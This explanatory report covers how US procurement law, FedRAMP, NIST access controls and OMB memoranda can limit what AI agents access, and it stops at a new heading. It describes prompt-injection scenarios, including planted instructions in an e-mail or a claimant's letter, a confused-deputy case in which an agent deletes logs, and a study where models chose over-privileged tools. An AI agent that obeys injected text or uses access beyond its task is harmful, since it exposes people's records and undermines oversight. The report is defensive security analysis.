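# Government purchasing rules and security certification as ways to limit what AI systems can access

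## Least privilege and the government's power as a buyer

Least privilege is the computer security rule that each person, program or device gets only the access its assigned task requires. Under this rule, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not medical files, and a backup program can copy a database but not edit it. The rule has become more important with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as reading files, sending messages or changing records.

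The US federal executive can press for least privilege in AI systems without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law, because it buys software from the companies that build these systems and sets the security rules for its own computers. It can write terms into contracts, require cloud services to pass a security assessment, and instruct agencies on how to use what they buy. Any buyer, public or private, can also ask a supplier for an independent audit. These routes differ in what they require, who checks compliance, and what a supplier risks by falling short. Some restrict only the people and companies around an AI system, not the system itself.

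### The principle, and why agents strain it

The standard formulation of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder on how a computer with many users can control who reaches which data. One of its eight design principles is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage an error can do. Narrow privileges also leave fewer programs able to interfere with one another, and fewer for investigators to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. In one example, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings, while its boarding agents can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline may keep that list from reservation staff so that a police request for it reaches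 the right level of management.

Two other principles in the same list show how to apply the rule. The first is that access should start from nothing and each permission should need a reason, so that anything the designers forget stays closed. The second is that the system should check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and they accepted that part of the protection can come from outside the computer, through "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences". Government purchasing relies heavily on contracts.

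Least privilege matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. Suppose an employee asks when tomorrow's meeting starts. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, so the worst outcome is a wrong time. An agent can look the answer up, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools it could use. One reads only the calendar, which is enough. The other opens the whole workspace, which also puts e-mails and files within the agent's reach. If an attacker has planted text in one of those e-mails that looks like an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection), the agent may obey it. An agent with only the calendar tool would not have opened the e-mail. According to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), agents are critical for security because they process untrusted content from outside while holding authority to use consequential tools.

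Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. An administrator can work out what access an ordinary program needs from its stated function, but a language model has no fixed function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as representing all possible programs at once, and reports that an agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not the current task calls for it. Fine-grained policies exist for agents that use separate, well-defined tools, but they are much less suited to agents that operate a browser, a phone or a whole computer.

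*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore divides the rule into five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the present step needs the tool that the agent has chosen
- which recipient, file or amount the agent may enter into the tool
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- how much authority the agent may pass to a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the task.

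A purchasing rule that only repeats the words "least privilege" settles none of these levels. Experience with older technology gives little reason to expect suppliers and agencies to settle them unprompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub, in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Agents now run on the same access arrangements, which engineers designed for people and conventional services.

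Yang and colleagues tested in simulation whether a buyer could rely on a model to choose the narrow tool by itself. Each of their 544 scenarios had a task and six tools, three with low privilege and three with high privilege. Any one of the tools could complete the task, so the model had no need for the broader ones. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models used high-privilege tools more often when tools failed. When the researchers injected temporary faults such as connection errors, GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, did so after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Instructing the models to prefer narrow tools gave only limited help under such faults, but additional training reduced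 the problem substantially.

The experiment shows that restraint varies greatly between models and weakens when they meet ordinary difficulties. A limit set outside the model, in the account and tools it is given, applies whichever tool the model would choose. The experiment cannot show how often agents overreach at work, where a suitable narrow tool may not exist.

### Three things a rule may limit

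When a benefits agency buys an AI agent to sort claims, a purchasing rule may limit any of three things, and people often use the word "access" to mean more than one of them.

**Vendor access** is the ability of the supplier's staff and subcontractors to see or use the customer's data. A rule on vendor access determines whether the supplier's engineers can read the claims and whether the supplier may use them to train its next model.

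**Agent permissions** are the data, tools and actions that the agent is technically able to use. They determine whether the agent's account can open tax records as well as claims, or change a payment as well as flag it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of tools visible to an agent as its standing authority. This view is useful for reading a contract because it includes tools the agent has not yet used.

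**Capability or autonomy** concerns what the model itself can do with any tool it receives, and how many steps it may take before it needs a person's approval. A rule on either might exclude a model with strong hacking skills, or require a caseworker to confirm each rejected claim.

One of these limits can be in place without the others. The agency could bar all of the supplier's employees from its data and still give the agent an administrator's account. It could also give the agent a tightly restricted account while the supplier keeps a copy of every claim that passes through. A very capable model with no tools may be less dangerous to the agency's records than a weak one that can delete them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle applies most directly to agent permissions, and to vendor access to the extent that the supplier's staff are also users. It offers little guidance on how capable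 a model should be.

Buyers can also set requirements for a model's behaviour without limiting its access. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to its acquisition leaders in support of presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Those directives concern what a model writes, so a model could satisfy them fully even if its account could read every file in a department.

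### Old statutes as the legal basis

Three existing bodies of law matter most for acting without new statutes, and Congress wrote none of them specifically for AI agents.

Federal procurement law gives the executive branch its power over contract terms. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for executive agencies, supplies standard clauses, and agencies add their own. A supplier that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, used this power for AI in 2026. It set 19 October as the start date for AI-specific contract language, which includes some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

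The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) governs the security of the government's own information. The U.S. Code's section on *Federal agency responsibilities* makes the head of each agency responsible for protection against unauthorized access, use and modification. This duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency. Agencies must test their security controls at least once a year. They must also follow federal security standards, policies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and directives from the Department of Homeland Security. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code covers OMB's power to require agencies to provide this protection.

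Much of the detail is in agency documents rather than the statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of controls, which are specific security measures that an organization can put in place and an assessor can check. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes least privilege as control AC-6. NIST can revise such a document, or add guidance for AI agents, without a vote in Congress.

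The third law, the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, covers cloud services, through which agencies reach many commercial AI models. It established FedRAMP within the GSA as the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services that process unclassified information for agencies. The U.S. Code requires FedRAMP's requirements to be consistent with NIST's standards. Under the Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), an agency must check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization and reuse existing assessments where practicable. Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023) explains that this creates a "presumption of adequacy", which means an agency should treat the existing assessment as sufficient but may add its own requirements where necessary.

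FedRAMP's history shows how far the executive can go before Congress acts. Until 2022 the programme rested only on a 2011 OMB memorandum, according to *FedRAMP Authorization Act*, a guide from the technology reseller Carahsoft. *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, described the programme as mandatory for all agency cloud deployments except those inside federal facilities that serve a single organization. For about eleven years, a memorandum issued under older law governed which cloud services agencies could use.

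This flexibility is also a weakness. FISMA requires protection "commensurate with the risk" and cost-effective measures, which leaves each agency head considerable discretion over how narrow an agent's account must be. A new administration can withdraw requirements that the previous one set by memorandum. Even within one administration, the U.S. Code lets the OMB director revise or repeal Homeland Security's directives if they depart from OMB policy. These laws also apply to a supplier mainly through what it sells to the government or operates for it, so they give the executive no general power over the agent that the same company sells to a hospital.

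### Contract conditions, authorizations, certificates and attestation reports

The four main security approvals impose very different obligations on their holders, although sales material often presents all approvals as interchangeable.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who pays the assessor | What the holder loses on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract condition | The buyer, in the contract | Often nobody assesses in advance; the buyer relies on the supplier's word or inspects at its own cost | Payment or the contract itself, with possible penalties for false statements |
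| Authorization to operate | A senior official of the agency that will use the system | For a cloud service, usually the provider; for an agency's own system, the agency | Permission to run the system in that agency |
| Certificate, such as ISO 27001 | A private certification body | The company that seeks the certificate | The certificate, and any sale that depends on it |
| Attestation report, such as SOC 2 | An independent accounting firm | The company whose controls the accountant examines | No permission; customers see the accountant's criticism and may leave |

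A contract condition is a promise that the buyer can enforce even if no outsider ever inspects the system. With an authorization to operate, an agency official accepts the risk of running a system. Under the U.S. Code, this step is separate from a FedRAMP authorization, though it may build on one, so one agency can refuse a cloud service that another accepts. The agency must send the GSA a copy of its authorization letter.

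A certificate records that a company met a published standard when the certification body examined it. An attestation report is an accountant's opinion on the company's own description of its controls. Neither has legal force over a sale by itself, but a buyer can make either one a condition of the contract. In both cases the company being assessed pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Professional rules and the risk to the assessor's reputation discourage leniency.

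FISMA adds one check that the supplier does not pay for. Every year, an agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog) or an outside auditor must evaluate the agency's security programme. The evaluation tests a representative subset of the agency's systems, so it may not cover a particular AI agent. Scope, meaning the systems, services and staff covered, matters just as much for private assessments, certificates and audit reports. A company can hold a valid certificate that covers its data centre but not its new agent product.

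### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory material. The law firm Wiley Rein identifies it as Executive Order 14434 and expects the new term to appear in solicitations and procurement guidance too (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording unless amended.

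The order defines "superintelligence" (SI) by borrowing the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. A simple program that ranks benefit claims is therefore "SI" in a federal memo. This is misleading to anyone who knows the term from the technology industry, where it usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The definition may change, because the order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI and possible changes to existing statutes (Dickey, *AI by any other name*, 2026).

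Agencies have adopted the term unevenly. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that both terms still appeared on several departments' websites in early December. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a company that sells to both the state and federal governments will encounter both terms.

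The change also means that some related security documents have different names. NIST had been preparing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. An overlay is a set of controls selected from a general catalogue and tailored to one type of system. On 20 October NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), or COSIS. It did not alter earlier publications, so the August 2025 concept paper still has the old title. The planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still part of the project.

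## NIST's access controls applied to an AI agent

Agencies can restrict an AI agent without waiting for the agent overlays, because NIST's general catalogue already covers software as well as people. Control AC-6, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, limits "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the access they need for their assigned tasks, and an AI agent is such a process.

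An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a security failure could do, and then starts from the baseline for that rating, a preselected subset of the catalogue. AC-6 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, so an agency that gives an agent's system a low rating can leave AC-6 out. NIST describes the controls as flexible and customizable, and many contain blanks for the agency to fill in. Two agencies can therefore meet the same control even if one reviews an agent's account every month and the other once a year.

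### What the five controls demand

| Control | What it demands | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, Account Management | Named staff approve, review and remove accounts | Account lists, approvals, last-login records |
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | The system applies the approved permissions to each request | Permission settings; tests in which the assessor tries a forbidden action |
| AC-5, Separation of Duties | The organization identifies duties that one person should not combine, and sets permissions to keep them apart | Lists of duties, role assignments |
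| AC-6, Least Privilege | Users and processes get only the access their assigned tasks need | Permission lists, task descriptions, records of privilege reviews |
| CM-7, Least Functionality | The system provides only essential functions, and the organization restricts the rest | Configuration settings, approved software lists, scans of running services |

NIST (2022) publishes a companion volume, SP 800-53A, with procedures for assessing each control. Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test the system. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, a vendor's summary of the volume, assessors must choose the method that suits the question rather than the most convenient one.

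Much of the evidence that assessors usually collect is meant for accounts held by people. A checklist for high-impact systems from AT&T (2018), which uses an earlier version of AC-2, has the assessor examine lists of active accounts, recently disabled accounts and recently departed employees, check the date of each user's last login, and interview the staff who manage accounts. For a non-user account, which is used by software, a recent login shows only that the software is still running. Lists of departed employees also don't include agents, so an agent's account can remain after its project ends without appearing on them. An assessor therefore also needs the name of the person responsible for each agent and a list of the agents and sub-agents that the agency has retired.

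AC-3 (access enforcement) and AC-6 (least privilege) are easy to confuse. If an agency gives its agent an administrator's account and the system correctly enforces that account's permissions, the agency meets AC-3. Only AC-6 covers whether the agent should have had that account.

The catalogue also contains enhancements, which are optional additions that strengthen a control. NIST lists ten for AC-6, and the moderate baseline includes six of them:

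- **AC-6(1):** the agency must explicitly authorize access to security functions, such as creating accounts.
- **AC-6(2):** anyone with a privileged account must use an ordinary one for ordinary work. STIG Viewer's *Non-privileged Access for Nonsecurity Functions* gives the reason as limiting exposure. An agent should not summarize a letter from an account that can also change permissions.
- **AC-6(5):** only specified staff or roles may have privileged accounts.
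- **AC-6(7):** the agency must periodically review privileges and remove those that nobody needs.
- **AC-6(9):** the system must log the use of privileged functions.
- **AC-6(10):** the system must stop ordinary users from carrying out privileged functions.

The periodic review in AC-6(7) matters most for an agent already in service, because staff tend to add permissions when a task fails and rarely remove them afterward.

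CM-7 limits what the system can do, regardless of who is using it. In the moderate baseline, it allows only software on an approved list to run. For an agent, the equivalent is an approved list of tools. A conventional scan of programs and network services may miss these tools, since one approved program can offer a model dozens of functions, so the assessor has to ask for a list of the functions the model can call.

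### An invented example: the benefits agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A federal benefits agency uses an AI agent to prepare disability claims for human caseworkers. The agent checks that each claim is complete, compares the stated income with tax data, and writes to claimants who have left something out. To save time, the agency gave it the same permissions as a supervisor who also administers the claims system. Over 60 working days, the agent prepares 9,000 claims from a database of 400,000. The agency then reviews the agent's permissions, as AC-6(7) requires.

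| System | Granted | Used, according to the logs | Reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Read, create, edit, close, delete, bulk export | Read, edit, close | Read, edit |
| Tax data | Read income summary, read full return, bulk export | Read income summary, read full return | Read income summary |
| Payments | View, change amount, change bank account, release | View | View |
| Correspondence | Read shared mailbox, search all mailboxes, draft letter, send letter, delete message | Read shared mailbox, draft letter, send letter | Read shared mailbox, draft letter, send letter |
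| Medical files | Read, edit, delete | Read | Read |
| Appeals | Read, edit | None | Read |
| Administration | Create accounts, change permissions, delete log entries | None | None |
| **Total permissions** | **26** | **10** | **9** |

The reduced set of permissions differs from the set in the logs because the logs show what the agent used, not what it needed. The agent had been closing claims that looked like duplicates, a decision the agency wants a caseworker to make. It had also opened full tax returns when the income summary contained the figure it needed. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models likewise chose broad tools when narrow ones would have been enough. The agency therefore removes the permissions to close claims and to open full tax returns. It keeps the permission to read appeals, which the agent had not used, because appeals arrive in a batch twice a year and none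 came during the 60 days.

A count of permissions also leaves out how many records each one covers. The agency limits the agent to the 150 claims in that day's queue instead of all 400,000. The agent still has nine permissions, but this limit probably protects claimants more than removing several of the unused permissions would.

Suppose an attacker submits a claim with a doctor's letter that contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them. The agent can no longer redirect payments to another bank account or delete the log entries, as it could before the review. It can still read the medical files and income summaries of up to 150 people and send them to the attacker. It can also mark complete claims as incomplete, which delays payments to people who may depend on them.

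The agency could respond by allowing letters only to the address on a claimant's record, but the agent has permission to edit claims, which include the address. It could change the address and then send the letter there, using only approved actions. To prevent this, the agency has to limit editing to the status and notes fields. The agency could also show the agent one claim at a time, so that a hijacked task exposes one person's records instead of 150, though the agent could still get that claim wrong.

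### Where the controls fall short

AC-6 limits access to what an assigned task requires, but an agent's task may be as loose as "prepare this claim". NIST's post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) warns that agents can pursue a goal by several unpredictable routes and may use unexpected tools or data. Even a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten password. If an agency grants too little access, the agent will often fail, but granting everything it might need leads back to something close to the original 26 permissions.

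The most detailed official guidance on granting and withdrawing an agent's access is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend granting access for each sub-task and withdrawing it when the sub-task ends. For high-impact actions, an agent should receive "just-in-time" credentials, issued when the agent needs them. A central service should check every request as it arrives. Otherwise, permission granted at start-up may still work after the reason for it has gone. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of a customer-support agent. Because the agent relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can use it to reach account management and then move on to the agents that handle billing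 and refunds.

NIST's catalogue has an enhancement, AC-2(6), for changing privileges while a system runs, but none of the three baselines includes it. An agency can therefore meet the moderate baseline with permissions that stay fixed from one annual review to the next. Just-in-time access also leaves open the hard question of who decides what access the agent needs for its next step. If the agency leaves that decision to the model, the limit is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

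Agents that work under a person's account are a more immediate problem. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their passwords, and that many developers run agents on their own computers with their own permissions. The agent can then access everything the person can, however small the task. The logs record the agent's actions under the person's name, so an assessor who examines accounts under AC-2 may find nothing unusual. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates it. Existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant software limited access without handing over a password, can do much of this inside an organization. The operator of a public-facing service has less control, because it may be unable to tell whether a customer or the customer's agent has logged in.

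An agent can also have more rights than the person who instructs it. This allows what security specialists call a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access persuades a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to do so. AC-3 would not stop this, because the system correctly applied the agent's permissions. Enhancement AC-6(8), which keeps software from running with more privilege than the person using it, comes closer to preventing it, but it too is outside all three baselines.

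Separation of duties is the existing control that comes closest to preventing harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as the change of address followed by the letter. NIST wrote this control, AC-5, with people's duties in mind. The joint guidance extends it to agents by suggesting separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that one agent reads untrusted documents and another acts on them. This doesn't help if the second agent simply does what the first tells it. The agencies warn that when one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the trusted agent can affect both.

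A person can also approve the risky step. The joint guidance calls for human approval before high-impact actions, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. NIST is more cautious about relying on approval. It warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" without reading them. The two positions are compatible if requests are rare. In the invented agency, a caseworker who had to approve 150 letters a day would soon stop reading them, but could check the handful that follow a change of address.

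The joint guidance also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would rule out the benefits agent, even with nine permissions, because it reads medical files.

### The overlays NIST has not yet published

An agent overlay could address several of these gaps by selecting enhancements that the baselines omit and explaining how to apply them, but NIST has not published one. By the time NIST renamed the project COSIS, it had posted only the August 2025 concept paper and a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or score).

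In the outline, NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with agents last, after predictive AI, generative AI and controls for AI developers. It planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026, but the October project page lists neither. NIST aimed to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, which now looks optimistic for the agent volume.

The outline gives some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. Its draft text for AC-6 applies least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. It suggests that organizations give each training pipeline, model service and monitoring agent its own identity, and restrict service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. It also accounts for changes in the permissions people and software need over the life of a model.

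However, this text changes only the discussion accompanying AC-6, not the requirement. The outline is meant for organizations that have already applied the moderate baseline, and it lets them tailor and apply the additional controls "on an as-needed basis". If NIST takes the same approach with agents, the overlay will explain AC-6 more fully without making it stricter.

Even without an overlay, AC-6 applies to the agent if the system's baseline includes it, and an assessor can record a failure if the benefits agent has a permission its task does not need, such as deleting records. But assessors have no common standard for the harder points. If one agency checks an agent's permissions at every step and another checks them only at start-up, the assessor has little basis for failing the second agency unless its own security plan calls for a check at each step. The result will depend on how precisely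 each agency described the agent's task and filled in the blanks in the controls. Two competent assessors could reasonably disagree, and a supplier whose agent passed at one agency cannot assume it will pass at another.

NIST's work on agent identity is also unfinished. It began with a concept paper of 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents. The paper consists largely of questions, such as how agents differ from other software and how an organization should identify them (NIST, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, highlights a question about keeping people accountable for agent actions that they approve. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses,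 according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

NIST has since published the August post on poor identity practices and, on 27 October, a second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has also released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. According to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre now takes feedback on a rolling basis and is still using it to decide the project's scope and whether to hold a demonstration. Assessors do not yet have a finished NIST guideline on agent identity to test an agent against.

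### How voluntary documents become binding

The joint guidance, the identity posts, the concept papers and the overlay outline are all voluntary. The joint guidance includes a disclaimer that its material is general and not legal advice. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that helped write the guidance, told readers to "read and implement" it in a notice of 1 May 2026, but set no deadline or penalty. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organizations to review it.

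SP 800-53 is voluntary for a private hospital but mandatory for a federal agency. The federal standard FIPS 200 requires agencies to select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, starting from the baseline for the system's impact level. Agencies may tailor that baseline if they document their reasons. FedRAMP builds its own baselines for cloud services from the same catalogue, and defence contracts cite SP 800-171, a shorter, related set of requirements for contractors' systems.

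Organizations also turn the catalogue into internal rules. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025) incorporates the SP 800-53 controls. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-6 Least Privilege* states that the university "shall" use least privilege for routine tasks and raise privileges only as a specific action requires. It makes the owner of each information resource responsible for putting the control in place. Applied to an AI agent, this rule comes close to the just-in-time access in the joint guidance, and the university did not need an AI overlay to write it.

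A contract can also make NIST's controls binding on a supplier. If an agency's contract requires AC-6 at the moderate baseline, the supplier must implement that control, whether or not NIST's document is binding elsewhere. Much of the joint guidance consists of recommendations, so a clause that tells a supplier to "consider" it adds almost nothing that a buyer could enforce. The buyer has to turn each recommendation into a duty, for example by requiring that the agent receive new credentials for each payment and that the supplier keep logs to prove it. The contract should also state which version of a document applies. If it cites only the catalogue as it stood at signing, an agent overlay that NIST publishes in 2027 will not bind the supplier until the parties amend the contract.

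## Executive memoranda and directives to federal agencies

The White House can tell all agencies at once how to apply NIST's controls to AI, rather than leaving each agency to decide. It usually does this through a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB director signs the memorandum and addresses it to the heads of executive departments and agencies, who must carry it out. Software companies have no duty to follow it, so to change what suppliers do, OMB has to tell agencies which terms to put in their contracts. A supplier takes on those duties only when it signs the contract. The GSA's contract clause for language models carries out parts of several memoranda this way.

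This indirect route takes time. OMB rewrote the purchasing rules for AI in April 2025, but the new rules applied only to solicitations issued from 30 September, 180 days later. They applied to an existing contract only when the agency used an option to renew or extend it. A memorandum's force also depends on its wording. "Must" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "where practicable" lets an agency explain why it did not comply.

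### The 2025 rules on using and buying AI

OMB Director Russell Vought issued the main government-wide rules in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) sets the rules for buying it.

Neither memorandum requires least privilege for AI agents, or contains any rule specific to agents. The provisions that come closest are these:

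| Subject | M-25-21, on using AI | M-25-22, on buying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to agency data | Agencies should build the capacity to share data for AI projects | A vendor may collect and keep data only when reasonably necessary for the contract |
| Training commercial AI on agency data | Contracts should prevent it unless the agency gives express permission | Contracts must permanently prohibit it for non-public data unless the agency explicitly consents |
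| High-impact AI | Agencies must apply seven minimum practices | Contracts must ensure compliance with those practices |
| Human oversight | Agencies must provide oversight suitable for high-impact uses | Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system |
| System security | Existing authorization rules continue to apply | The system needs an authorization to operate before deployment |

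The firmest limits are on vendor access. Under M-25-22, a vendor supplying an AI agent to process benefits claims could not keep those claims longer than the contract reasonably required, or use them to train a product it sells to others. The vendor also should not have access to the data the agency uses to test the agent independently.

M-25-21 leans towards wider access to an agency's own data. It directs agencies to remove barriers to AI, and a footnote encourages them to "maximize appropriate access to and sharing of" data that they or third parties hold. This is compatible with least privilege, since an agency can share data between departments and still give each AI agent a narrow account. But it enlarges the pool of data that a badly configured agent could reach.

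Both memoranda leave agent permissions to the general security rules. M-25-21 "does not address general issues related to Federal information and information systems" and refers agencies to the authorization procedure in Circular A-130, OMB's standing policy on managing information. M-25-22 requires an authorization to operate for any AI system that an agency runs or a contractor runs for it. The requirement for least privilege therefore comes from the system's NIST baseline, if that baseline includes control AC-6. An agency could comply with both memoranda while running its agent from an administrator's account, if the official who authorized the system accepted the risk.

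Under M-25-22, agencies "should consider" requiring a supplier to notify them before it adds new AI features. This optional contract term would help agencies control agent permissions, because a new feature may give an agent a new tool. Without the term, an agency that approved an agent for drafting letters might learn only later that an update had also enabled it to send them.

Agencies can go further than the memoranda require. M-25-21 gave them 270 days to align their cybersecurity policies with it and to write a policy on generative AI. An agency could use either policy to require a separate account for each AI agent.

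The purchasing rules also do not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that uses it to correct spelling. When deciding whether a product is excluded, agencies have to consider whether the public can readily buy it and whether it has substantial functions other than AI. An office suite with a built-in agent would be hard to classify because it is widely available and people mainly use it to write documents, but its agent may be able to search every mailbox that the user can open.

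### High-impact AI and human oversight

The stricter rules in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Fifteen categories of use are presumed to qualify, including decisions on benefits, medical diagnosis and federal hiring. For these uses, an agency must:

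- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop the AI
- monitor the AI in service
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer human review and appeals to those affected, when appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. OMB can ask for the documents, but the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using noncompliant AI.

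The test for high-impact AI concerns the consequences of a system's output, not how much the system can access. An agent that only arranges meetings but can open a whole workspace probably falls outside the high-impact rules, although a hidden instruction in an email could make it leak an entire office's files. A model that scores benefit claims for fraud is presumed to be high-impact, even though it may have no tools. An agency that restricted permissions only for its high-impact systems would miss some of the agents that most need restriction.

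Agencies also have some room to decide which AI uses fall into the category that needs more risk management. The invented benefits agent described earlier prepares claims, but a caseworker decides them, so an official could conclude that the agent's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The official would have to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency would have to publish a summary. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel agency took a similar view of some hiring tools in August, when it told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not fall into this category.

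The oversight rule requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when that is practicable and fits existing practice. It does not require a person to approve each action. A footnote gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for approval.

Even this flexible rule depends on having enough staff. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considered human oversight unsustainable after workforce cuts. That is one official's view, but it makes limits on agent permissions more attractive, because an agency has to staff an approval step for as long as the agent runs. If the agent lacks a permission, nobody has to watch for misuse of it. Agencies still need skilled people to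 decide which permissions to remove, but far fewer of them.

### Waivers, pilots and national security systems

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular application. The officer must first find, in a written assessment of that system, that following the practice would on balance harm safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's essential work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

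These are fairly strong safeguards against casual waivers, particularly the duty to publish. Their weak point is that M-25-21 makes the same officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency and for excusing it from the rules. An agency could also easily present a shortage of reviewers as an impediment to operations.

Pilot projects are exempt without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People who may interact with the AI must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. None of these conditions limits what data a pilot may use. An agency could test an AI agent on live medical files for three months, subject only to its ordinary security and privacy rules.

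The largest exemption is for national security systems, which are broadly those that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. Neither 2025 memorandum covers AI that is part of such a system. The exemption depends on the system rather than the department, so M-25-21 generally still applies to AI in a Pentagon payroll office. Intelligence agencies have a wider exemption and do not have to follow the purchasing memorandum or the high-impact rules.

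OMB holds that other policies govern these systems, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The President also gave national security agencies separate instructions in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the instructions call for closer partnerships with AI companies and for agencies to guard advanced models and data centres against foreign adversaries. That protection limits who can access the models. What the models themselves can access is a separate issue, and it may be more serious in a classified network than in a benefits office.

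### How quickly OMB can impose contract terms

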